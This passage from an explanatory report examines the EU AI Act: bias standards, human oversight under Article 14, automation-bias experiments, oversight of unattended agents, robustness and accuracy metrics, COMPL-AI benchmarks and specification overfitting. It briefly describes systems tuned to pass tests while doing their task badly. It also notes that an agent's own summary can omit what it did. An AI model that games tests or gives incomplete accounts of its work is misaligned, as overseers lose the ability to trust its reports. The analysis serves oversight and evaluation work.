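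Deman concludes that the Act regulates bias as a technical fault and leaves discrimination to existing law. This division is reasonable, but existing law mostly works through complaints, and people rarely know that an algorithm has disadvantaged them. The permission to process sensitive data in the current Article 4a helps, because providers cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them.

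The European standards bodies are drafting a standard, prEN 18283, that is supposed to supply the missing detail. They opened the draft for public comment in October 2026, according to Napolitano. They could build on a CEN-CENELEC technical report, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), which describes several fairness measures without choosing one, and on a later technical specification on treating unwanted bias. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, stresses that the specification is a recommendation and not a standard.

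The new draft contains "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias, according to the official summary on *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN. The draft covers bias from an algorithm's design as well as bias in data, so it is broader than Article 10. Meding cautions that a standard cannot necessarily go beyond what the Act requires. The summary mentions no preferred measure or maximum gap.

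It also describes the bias in question as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The maker of the hiring tool in the worked example could therefore specify equal predictive value, pass its own test and never mention that the tool selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. Napolitano argues that companies will keep considerable power over what counts as fair, which seems right given this wording.

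Some of that freedom is unavoidable, since no single measure suits both a hiring tool and a cancer classifier. But the standard could require providers to report all three measures wherever they can calculate them, and to state which one they prioritised and why. Equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination, would then have something specific to challenge. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide from their European network, already explains how to use high-risk systems' technical documentation for this purpose.

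## Whether people can oversee every system

People may be unable to oversee some AI systems. A system may act too fast for anyone to follow, or its supervisors may simply accept whatever it recommends. The Parliament asked only that people could "appropriately" control and oversee each system, so how strict its principle was depends on what counts as oversight.

### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

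A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, which engineers call keeping a human "in the loop". For example, a recruiter can read every application that a hiring tool recommends rejecting, and can overrule the tool.

Alternatively, the system acts on its own while someone watches and can step in or switch it off, like an operator in a power station's control room. This is usually called "on the loop" oversight.

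People can also review decisions afterwards, by checking a sample or responding to complaints. A loan applicant who asks a bank employee to reconsider an automated refusal relies on this kind of oversight.

Requiring a person's approval can stop a mistake before it does harm, but it limits the system to that person's speed. Monitoring lets the system work faster, but prevents harm only if the person notices trouble in time. Later review is inexpensive and can be thorough, but it comes too late for a patient who has already had the wrong operation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining types of oversight according to what is at stake. For example, a bank might monitor most payments and have an employee approve those above a certain value.

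### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems. According to the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider can build them into the system, tell the deployer which ones to adopt, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

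- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. The text supports this, because it requires approval of individual results in only one case. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for police and border authorities. Lawmakers would hardly have needed the rule if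 Article 14 already required someone to approve every output.

Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. This matters because even a well-designed override button is of little use if an employer gives its recruiters only 20 seconds per application. The Legal Affairs Committee recognised this problem in its 2022 opinion for the European Parliament. It proposed a recital under which overseers would also get "psychological support", presumably because staff can find it uncomfortable to contradict a system their employer has paid for.

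### The objection that some systems are too fast

In *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (September 2023), the Federation of German Industries argued that direct human oversight is sometimes impossible because some processes are too fast, human intervention can be dangerous, and oversight can conflict with ergonomic requirements. It warned that an oversight duty "might constitute a de-facto ban" on highly automated uses.

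The federation gave no examples, but they are easy to find. Software that disconnects an overloaded power line has to act within a fraction of a second, so nobody can approve the decision first. Cutting the power to a surgical robot during an incision could injure the patient.

None of the drafts required people to approve every decision, though this objection would be a strong one against such a duty. Even the Commission's original bill, which EUR-Lex prints beside the Parliament's amendments, applied its list of oversight abilities only "as appropriate to the circumstances". Its least realistic requirement was that overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The Parliament changed this to "sufficiently understand", and the final Act has "properly understand".

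The federation found the Parliament's version of Article 14 acceptable because it adapted oversight to the context and the level of automation. That version also waived the stop button where human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance" of the system. The performance exception was too broad, because almost any interruption makes a system perform worse for a while, so a provider could have used the exception to leave out the button.

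Lawmakers dropped both exceptions, so the maker of a surgical robot will normally have to design a safe way to stop it, for example by making the instruments hold still while the surgeon takes over. If a system has no safe way to stop, its maker can still argue that a stop button is not "appropriate" and provide another way to intervene, such as switching to a simpler controller.

The federation rejected the Parliament's proposed addition that oversight should "allow for thorough investigation after an incident". It thought this did not belong in an article about how companies design systems before selling them. But investigation is one of the few kinds of oversight that work for very fast systems, because engineers can spend a week finding out why a decision was wrong even if it was made in a hundredth of a second, too quickly for them to vet.

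The position paper also stated that the required oversight sometimes makes a system not worthwhile for industrial deployers. This objection concerns the cost of oversight and does not show that oversight is impossible. If a high-risk system saves money only without proper supervision, the company probably should not be using it.

### How many people a fraud filter needs

Cost can still rule out some kinds of oversight. Suppose a bank's fraud filter screens 10 million payments a day and flags 0.5% of them, or 50,000. If an employee needs five minutes to check each flagged payment, checking them all takes about 4,170 hours a day. The bank would need about 520 people working eight-hour shifts without a break, and more to cover weekends and holidays. The general principles article would have covered such a filter whether or not it counted as high-risk.

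| What the bank checks each day | Payments | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 10,000,000 | 833,000 | 104,000 |
| Every flagged payment | 50,000 | 4,170 | 520 |
| The largest tenth of flagged payments | 5,000 | 417 | 52 |
| A random sample of flagged payments | 1,000 | 83 | 10 |

A large bank could afford 520 reviewers, though it might not want to pay for them. They would also be too slow for instant payments in euros, which have to arrive within ten seconds, so the bank would have to hold or refuse a flagged payment and check it later.

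The reviewers' work would also be monotonous. Suppose 1,000 of the day's payments are fraudulent and the filter flags 800 of them. Only 1.6% of flagged payments would then be fraudulent, so a reviewer who checks 96 a day would see one or two frauds. A reviewer who cleared every flagged payment without looking would be right more than 98% of the time.

The sample of a thousand payments in the last row is far cheaper to check. It is enough to estimate, to within about three percentage points, what share of flagged payments are honest, and the bank can adjust the filter if that share is too high. But sampling does not help an honest customer whose flagged payment is not in the sample. It is also a poor way to find the 200 frauds that the filter missed among almost 10 million other payments, so the bank will mostly learn about those from its customers.

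### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Hiring enough reviewers helps only if they notice errors. Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, and most of the recent experiments concern medicine.

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions that these figures may not carry over to a real clinic because the product was simulated.

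Training does not solve the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

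The trial was small, the cases were fictitious, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o. Even so, wrong advice misled these physicians, who had far more preparation than most recruiters will get. That raises doubts about how well Article 14 can work, since it requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Better models may not make supervision easier. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that users come to trust an accurate system, and that the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

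Explaining an AI system's recommendations does not reliably help people oversee it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, which is often when they most need to check it.

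Warnings about particular cases seem to work better. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained three planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians still relied partly on AI to judge when the advice might be wrong.

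Hiring is closer to the kind of decision the AI Act was written for. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that the Commission's research centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

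The warning made little difference, and participants followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they preferred men.

But these professionals often did not follow the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. Letting people override a system so they can correct its bias therefore also lets them introduce their own.

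Overriding a system can also reduce accuracy. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score was 76% for those who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who could not use it.

Some results are more encouraging. Researchers found that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot that assisted specialist consultations, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had its help and those who did not. That is decent evidence that the doctors were not copying from the chatbot, but the trial did not test whether they would notice a mistake.

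People catch some errors, but how many they catch varies greatly with the task. A company therefore has to measure how well its overseers perform, rather than assume they are effective because they are qualified and able to intervene.

### Making the organisation responsible

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could provide the oversight required. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

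Much of the evidence Green found was discouraging. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrode risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

Green's main worry was that oversight rules create a false sense of security. An agency can buy a bad algorithm, assign an employee to oversee it, and blame the employee when something goes wrong. Green proposed making the institution responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

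Requiring public approval makes sense for a welfare office but would be excessive for a bank's fraud filter, while the demand for evidence suits both. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that the Act should require tests of human oversight. One method is to plant known errors and count how many the overseers catch. Airports already do this with baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays, and a bank could add known frauds to its reviewers' queue. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that until Article 14 applies in December 2027, customers who want proof that a system's human backup is real will have to demand it in their contracts.

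If the overseers fail the test, the cause may be how the organisation has set up their job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A recruiter with 20 seconds per application may have the power but not the knowledge. Intentions can also be a problem, since participants interviewed after the Commission's experiment told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

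*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for companies that use language models in hiring, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside exceptional situations. An employer can change most of the practices these questions cover.

An organisation can also oversee a system without looking at individual decisions as they happen. Managers at the bank could let the filter delay payments but never close accounts. They could check a sample of its decisions every day, and switch to an older filter if the current one blocks too many honest customers. At the umbrella company, a manager could compare the forecasts with actual sales once a month and order by hand if they were badly wrong. That would surely have been "appropriate" oversight under the Parliament's principle, and it would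 cost the company almost nothing.

When people check only the system as a whole, nobody may look at a particular person's case. A hiring tool can do well in a sample of its decisions and still wrongly reject an applicant. EU privacy law partly deals with this by restricting fully automated decisions with serious effects and giving people a right to human intervention in many of those it allows. But as Green notes, that right puts the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom do not know about the right or lack the means to use it. For decisions as serious as hiring, an employer should therefore check the whole system and also have a person review doubtful cases before rejecting anyone.

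### Agents that work unattended

All these experiments tested people on separate recommendations. A software agent may take thousands of steps towards a goal while its user is asleep. If it takes 2,000 steps overnight and each approval takes 30 seconds, its user would need almost 17 hours to approve them all.

Most of those steps, such as opening a web page, are harmless. A company could require approval only for steps that are hard to undo, such as paying an invoice, deleting files or emailing a customer. The Parliament used a similar idea elsewhere in its amendments (published on EUR-Lex), which would have required the Commission, when updating the high-risk list, to consider how easily people could reverse or remedy an outcome.

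People should probably have to approve only a few steps. The physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, and wrong advice still misled them. An office worker who has to approve a hundred steps between meetings is unlikely to be more careful.

Selective approval also misses harm that no single step causes. The recruiting agent that writes to five candidates and ignores the rest takes no separate rejection step for its user to approve. The employer would have to review the whole task, for example by checking a list of everyone the agent considered. That list should come from an automatic log, since an agent's own summary can leave things out.

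Stopping an agent can require as much care as stopping a robot. If someone interrupts it while it is moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. To reach a "safe state", the agent would have to finish or undo the current operation before stopping. A stop button is also useless if nobody is watching the agent overnight. The company can instead set limits in advance, such as a spending cap, a time limit and access to only some of its accounts.

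People can still oversee an agent, but mostly before and after it works. Somebody chooses the task and the limits, approves a few important steps, and checks the results, so it is important to know who that person is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions for real human control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. The paper's example of failure is a ration shop in India where Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, denied someone food and no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

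A company that uses agents could meet the second condition by naming an employee who sets each agent's limits and has the authority to shut it down. The general principles article would not clearly have required this, because the Parliament left accountability off its list.

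## Turning a principle into a test

An employer can test its overseers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. Most principles need more work before anyone can count anything. Suppose the phone company wants to check whether its chatbot gives customers equal access. It could get from the principle to a test in five steps:

- Value: customers should have equal access to help.
- Criterion: people who are still learning German should get as much help as fluent speakers.
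- Indicator: the share of each group's questions that the chatbot answers correctly.
- Measurement: staff ask it 500 questions in fluent German, ask the same 500 in the way learners might write them, and mark the answers.
- Pass mark: the two shares differ by no more than five percentage points.

A report from the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) set out a method built on the first four steps, labelled values, criteria, indicators and observables. An observable is something a tester can see or count. The pass mark, meaning how good a result must be, is a further decision.

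Every step can go wrong. The criterion covers language learners but not blind customers. The indicator counts correct answers but leaves out people who give up before they get one. Employees may have written the learners' questions, with mistakes that real learners rarely make. Someone may have picked five points because it was a round number. The company could also pass the test by making the chatbot worse for fluent speakers.

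These problems are hard to avoid because nobody can observe fairness or robustness directly. As *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* explains, developers have to measure something else and assume that it correlates with the quality they care about. If that assumption is wrong, the measurement is unreliable.

### Robustness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but sets no metric or threshold. Engineers often call a system robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. That definition is too vague to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides it into two questions: what has to stay stable, and against which disturbances.

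Some measure of performance has to stay stable, and the right measure depends on which mistakes matter. A video filter for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly all the videos it lets through are harmless, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop owner who wants to catch most shoplifters may care more about recall, the share of shoplifters the system detects, and accept some false alarms.

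The relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the model. A self-driving car needs protection against people who try to mislead its cameras, while a forecast of how a virus will spread may not. Blur and bad weather affect images, whereas typos and unusual phrasing affect text. Design choices can also make a model more fragile. For example, batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising neural network training, tends to improve accuracy but makes some networks easier to fool.

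Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks for detecting disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides against six methods of altering images to cause mistakes, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams used the same metric, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. But a network may perform well on altered images and still do badly on a new population, or the reverse.

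An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. A classifier checks 1,000 X-rays for tuberculosis, 100 of which come from people who have it. Testers then repeat this with three kinds of disturbance.

| X-rays | Ill people found (of 100) | Healthy people cleared (of 900) | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 830 | 92% | 90% |
| Slightly blurred | 72 | 828 | 90% | 72% |
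| From another scanner | 88 | 752 | 84% | 88% |
| Altered to fool the classifier | 20 | 290 | 31% | 20% |

Suppose the classifier passes if its performance falls by no more than five percentage points. If the testers measure accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, it passes on blurred images and fails on the other scanner. If they measure recall, the results are reversed. If they measure accuracy but allow a fall of ten points, it passes on both. It fails badly on the altered images in all three cases, though this may matter little if nobody outside the hospital can tamper with its X-rays.

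A clinic that takes X-rays in a van, where patients often move, should worry about blur, because it would make the classifier miss 18 more ill people. A hospital about to replace its scanner should worry about 78 extra false alarms. If the provider only had to report that its product had passed "a robustness test", it could choose the most flattering result. A useful pass mark has to specify the disturbance, its strength, the metric and the setting.

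Tamponi and colleagues suggest that standards bodies maintain a shared repository of recommended tests for different fields, which providers could add to. The repository would help a small company that doesn't know where to start, but the company would still have to know how people will use its product.

### Accuracy

Accuracy involves just as many choices, although it sounds more objective. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) begins with a skin cancer app whose maker claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as well across the whole population by telling everyone they don't have it.

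The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems. The Commission has explained that this means a system's ability to perform its task, not the statistic of the same name. Somebody still has to decide how to measure that ability, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices. Each combines a technical question with a value judgement:

| Choice | Technical question | Value judgement |
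|---|---|---|
| Which metrics to use | How does each metric behave when the disease is rare? | How much worse is a missed cancer than a needless referral? |
| How to balance them | How do different weights change the ranking? | Can a good result on one metric make up for a bad one on another? |
| How to measure them | How large is the margin of error? | Which groups of patients need results of their own? |
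| Where to set the pass mark | How well do doctors do on the same images? | Is it enough to match them? |

Suppose 10,000 people could use one of two apps, and 20 of them have melanoma. The last row shows the program that always answers "no".

| | Melanomas found | Melanomas missed | Healthy people referred | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 18 | 2 | 480 | 95.2% | 3.6% | 90% |
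| App B | 12 | 8 | 48 | 99.4% | 20% | 60% |
| Always "no" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 99.8% | None | 0% |

Ranking by accuracy puts the useless program first and the app that finds the most cancers last. App A finds six more melanomas than App B but sends 432 more healthy people to a doctor, which is 72 for each extra melanoma. Anyone who thinks missing a melanoma is more than 72 times as bad as a needless referral should prefer App A. Doctors can describe both harms, but no experiment will show how many times worse one is than the other. Some people would reject the comparison because it weighs patients' lives against the efficiency of a health service.

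Developers often combine precision and recall into one figure, the F-score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A larger β gives recall more weight. With the usual value of 1, App A scores 0.07 and App B scores 0.30. App A scores higher only if β is above about 6.4. Hardly anyone could have an opinion about whether β should be 6.4, though a patient or a judge could have one about 72 needless referrals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that separate figures make such choices easier to see, although the provider then needs a pass mark for each.

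The measurements are also uncertain. App A found 18 of 20 melanomas, but with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The test data must resemble the people who will use the app, since melanoma can look different in different populations. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of black patients and still include almost no black women. Collecting more of their images costs money, so somebody has to decide which groups to spend it on.

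The pass mark depends on what the app is for. If it replaces yearly checks by a dermatologist for high-risk patients, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think it should do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower score may be enough. Even "as good as a doctor" is ambiguous, because it could mean the average doctor or the best one.

The Act at least makes providers document some of this. They must list and justify their metrics and state how accurate the system is for relevant groups. An auditor who reads that a provider chose App B can then ask why it accepted eight missed melanomas. The duty to document these choices is clearer than a duty to "be accurate", even though lawmakers didn't settle which choice is right.

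### Five methods compared

Several organisations have tried to build all or part of the chain for other people to use.

The expert group's 2020 checklist, ALTAI, is easy to start using and covers every kind of AI. But developers answer its questions themselves, so any optimism they have about their system will affect the result.

The German electrical engineering association VDE turned the Bertelsmann Stiftung's approach into a specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (2022). VDE modelled its A to G scale on the energy labels for household appliances. Hallensleben (2023), who led the project, gives "Privacy A, Transparency D, Fairness B" as a sample result. Keeping the grades separate stops good privacy from hiding poor transparency. According to the ADR Association's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*,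 consumers, companies and public bodies can use such descriptions to define what they require, so a hospital could insist on at least a B for robustness. But the X-ray classifier might deserve an A with one scanner and a D with another, so the hospital would need to know the conditions under which the grade was given.

The 2024 catalogue by Corrêa and Mönig has a separate risk scale for each principle. It rates weather forecasting as minimal risk for fairness but high risk for safety and robustness, which is more useful than a single label for the whole system. Under its safety and robustness guidance, developers should evaluate their systems openly, have a "red team" simulate attacks, and arrange human oversight. High-risk systems should also go through standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, but the catalogue sets no minimum score.

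AI Verify, which Singapore's government released in 2022, combines software tests with checks on how a company develops and manages its AI. The original tests covered the fairness, robustness and explainability of models that make predictions from tables or images. A separate tool for language models, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024. AI Verify reports a system's results but does not define what result is good enough.

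COMPL-AI, by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, is narrower. It runs benchmarks on language models and links the results to the AI Act, but it is not an official test of compliance.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | A developer's answers | A self-assessment with advice | Any AI system |
| VDE's specification | Evidence for each indicator | A grade from A to G for each value | Products with AI that need a high level of trust |
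| Corrêa and Mönig's catalogue | Facts about the system and its use | A risk level and a list of requirements for each principle | Any AI system |
| AI Verify | A model, test data and company records | Test results and process checks | At first, models for tables and images |
| COMPL-AI | A language model and details of its training | Scores from 0 to 1 | Language models |

The survey *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (2024) lists both ALTAI and VDE's specification as independent of any domain. Because they are general, they suit both the hiring tool and the umbrella forecaster, but their users must work out the specific tests themselves. COMPL-AI can supply ready-made tests because it covers only one kind of model.

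### What COMPL-AI found

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, started with the six principles that Recital 27 defines. They looked for requirements in the Act that fit each principle, then chose existing benchmarks for as many of those requirements as they could. To test robustness, for example, they reworded exam questions or added spelling mistakes and checked whether the models still answered correctly. To test transparency, they used 74 questions, some deliberately misleading, to see whether a model would claim to be human.

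They tested 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several from Meta's Llama family. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.84, while Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B had the lowest, 0.72. The range was much wider for some principles than for others:

| Principle | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | 0.99 | 1.00 |
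| Transparency | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Developers have long since replaced all these models, so the scores are now mainly useful for judging the tests. Guldimann and colleagues explain that the benchmarks could not detect memorised personal data in any model. They lacked most models' training data and had to guess what a model might have memorised, so the perfect privacy scores are weak evidence that the models had memorised no personal data. The traceability scores are more informative. Every model scored 0 because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise AI-generated text.

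Some principles lost most of their content when they were turned into benchmarks. For well-being, Guldimann and colleagues looked at the energy used in training and at whether models produced toxic text, but not at long-term effects on democracy. They had no way to measure explainability. To assess whether people could interpret a model's output, they checked whether its confidence matched how often it was right. This is useful, but it doesn't tell a user why a model is 80% sure. Human oversight has no score because it depends on the people and software around the model.

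The overall score is a simple average, so GPT-4 Turbo's 0.84 combines 1.00 for privacy with 0.68 for fairness. But a company cannot make up for illegal discrimination by protecting data well. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* notes that the scores are relative and proposes no threshold for compliance.

In a later round, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI tested two small DeepSeek R1 models that DeepSeek had built from models by Meta and Alibaba. The DeepSeek models came last for cybersecurity and below average for bias, and did worse on both than the models they were built from. But they produced less toxic text, so a company that looked only at toxicity would have thought DeepSeek's changes were an improvement.

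The researchers have since rebuilt the benchmark suite. The aims listed on the project's page, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), include covering more of the Act's principles and technical requirements and supporting the code of practice for general-purpose models. The researchers also want the tests to stay challenging for the most advanced models, so they are addressing problems such as tests that have become too easy and questions that have leaked into training data. The new suite includes harder exams and real programming tasks. Its scores are not comparable with those from 2024, even where a benchmark has the same name, so nobody can use them to tell whether models have become more compliant. The current suite has no privacy test, which is arguably better than having one that every model passes.

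Other researchers doubt that existing benchmarks cover the right subjects. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks covered in the Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. They found a deep mismatch between the questions and those risks, since nobody had designed the benchmarks to measure systemic risks.

*All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which the non-profit Aithos tried 12 leading models in ten scenarios based on the GDPR and the AI Act, including psychological profiling and inferring people's emotions. All 12 failed core checks, and some broke the law in up to 93% of the scenarios tested. "Broke the law" is loose wording, because the Act imposes duties on companies, not models. Still, a model that gives unbiased answers to exam questions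 might readily help an employer monitor workers' moods, which COMPL-AI's 2024 tests would not have detected.

### Specification overfitting

Once developers know the test, they can build a system that scores well on it but does its main task badly or undermines the aim behind the test. This is called specification overfitting.

In the X-ray example, a classifier that calls every patient healthy is right about 900 of the 1,000 X-rays, whether they are sharp, blurred or deliberately altered. Its accuracy never falls, so it passes every robustness test in the example, yet it finds no cases of tuberculosis. More realistically, a developer might train a classifier on blurred images until it passed the blur test, and not notice that it had become worse at reading sharp ones.

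*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* reviews how researchers deal with this risk. A keyword search of major AI conferences and journals found 1,172 papers from 2018 to mid-2023. The reviewers then focused on the most cited relevant papers in each field and analysed 74 of them.

Of these, 62 tried to improve a system's score on an extra metric, such as one for fairness or robustness. Sixteen of them did not properly check for specification overfitting. They reported at most one extra metric and one overall measure of performance, which can hide a large decline in rare cases. Of all 74 papers, 59 gave no advice on how developers should use the metric, and only one gave a concrete recommendation, for predictions in healthcare.

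The review counted missing checks rather than damaged systems, so it cannot show how often specification overfitting happens. Many of the papers also reduced the risk by reporting several metrics. But people who write standards are likely to draw on well-known papers like these, which offer plenty of metrics and very little advice on using them.

According to the review, the AI Act assumes that every requirement has a metric that measures it accurately, and that changing a system to satisfy the metric will not make it worse overall. COMPL-AI's missing scores for oversight and explainability are good evidence against the first assumption. The second is also doubtful, though the Act offers some protection because high-risk systems must meet several requirements at once. For example, the classifier that calls everyone healthy would pass a robustness test, but its provider could hardly claim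 an appropriate level of accuracy.

As simple precautions, a company can keep part of its test data from the developers, report results on the main task alongside every extra metric, examine rare cases separately, and change the tests from time to time. Changing the tests makes it harder to compare results over the years, as COMPL-AI's new version shows, but old results are of little use if developers have learned to pass the test.

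### Why use an imperfect test?

Even with all these problems, a test can be better than none. A driving test lasts less than an hour and learners can practise the likely routes, but few people would rather let everyone drive without one.

The reply is most convincing when a company uses a test to find faults. HateCheck, which the review discusses, tests hate-speech detectors on 29 abilities, such as telling a hateful sentence from one that quotes it in order to condemn it. According to the HateCheck paper, a good score shows only that a detector lacks certain weaknesses. A bad score is more informative because it shows the developer what to work on. Similarly, the phone company would learn something useful if its chatbot misunderstood a third of the learners' questions, even if staff had written those questions imperfectly.

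Testing also exposes value judgements. A company that releases App B has accepted more missed melanomas in return for fewer needless referrals, even if it never calculates the trade-off. Once the figures are written down, doctors and patients can object to that choice.

The reply is weaker when people treat a pass as proof. A hospital that bought the X-ray classifier because of a robustness certificate and stopped checking its results could be worse off than one that had no certificate and stayed cautious. If passing also protects the provider legally, the provider has less reason to look for problems that the test missed. For a hiring tool or a medical device, a pass should therefore be a minimum, and the provider should keep checking how the system performs in use.

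Much simpler tests are enough for most AI. The umbrella company could hide the last three months of sales from its model, ask the model to forecast them, and compare the results with a basic rule such as "the same as this week last year". If the model did no better than the rule, the company would not need it. A short note of the result would also be decent evidence of best efforts on robustness. The phone company could keep a similar record for its chatbot, listing the questions it asked, the gap it found and its reason for choosing five points. An authority that disagreed with the five points would then have a specific choice to challenge.

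## European technical standards and who writes them

The phone company had to design its own test and choose its own pass mark. Makers of high-risk systems should eventually get more help from technical standards that turn the AI Act's requirements into procedures an engineer can follow. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), are writing them. Following the standards is optional but brings a legal advantage, so the people who write them have a good deal of influence over what the Act means in practice.

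### From legal requirement to standard

The standard on quality management is further along than any other, so it is the best example of the procedure. A quality management system is a company's set of internal rules for doing its work properly. At a company that sells a hiring tool, the rules might cover who approves a new version, who keeps the test results and who contacts the authorities if something goes wrong.

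Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists what that system must cover, such as testing procedures, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. It does not specify what makes a testing procedure good.

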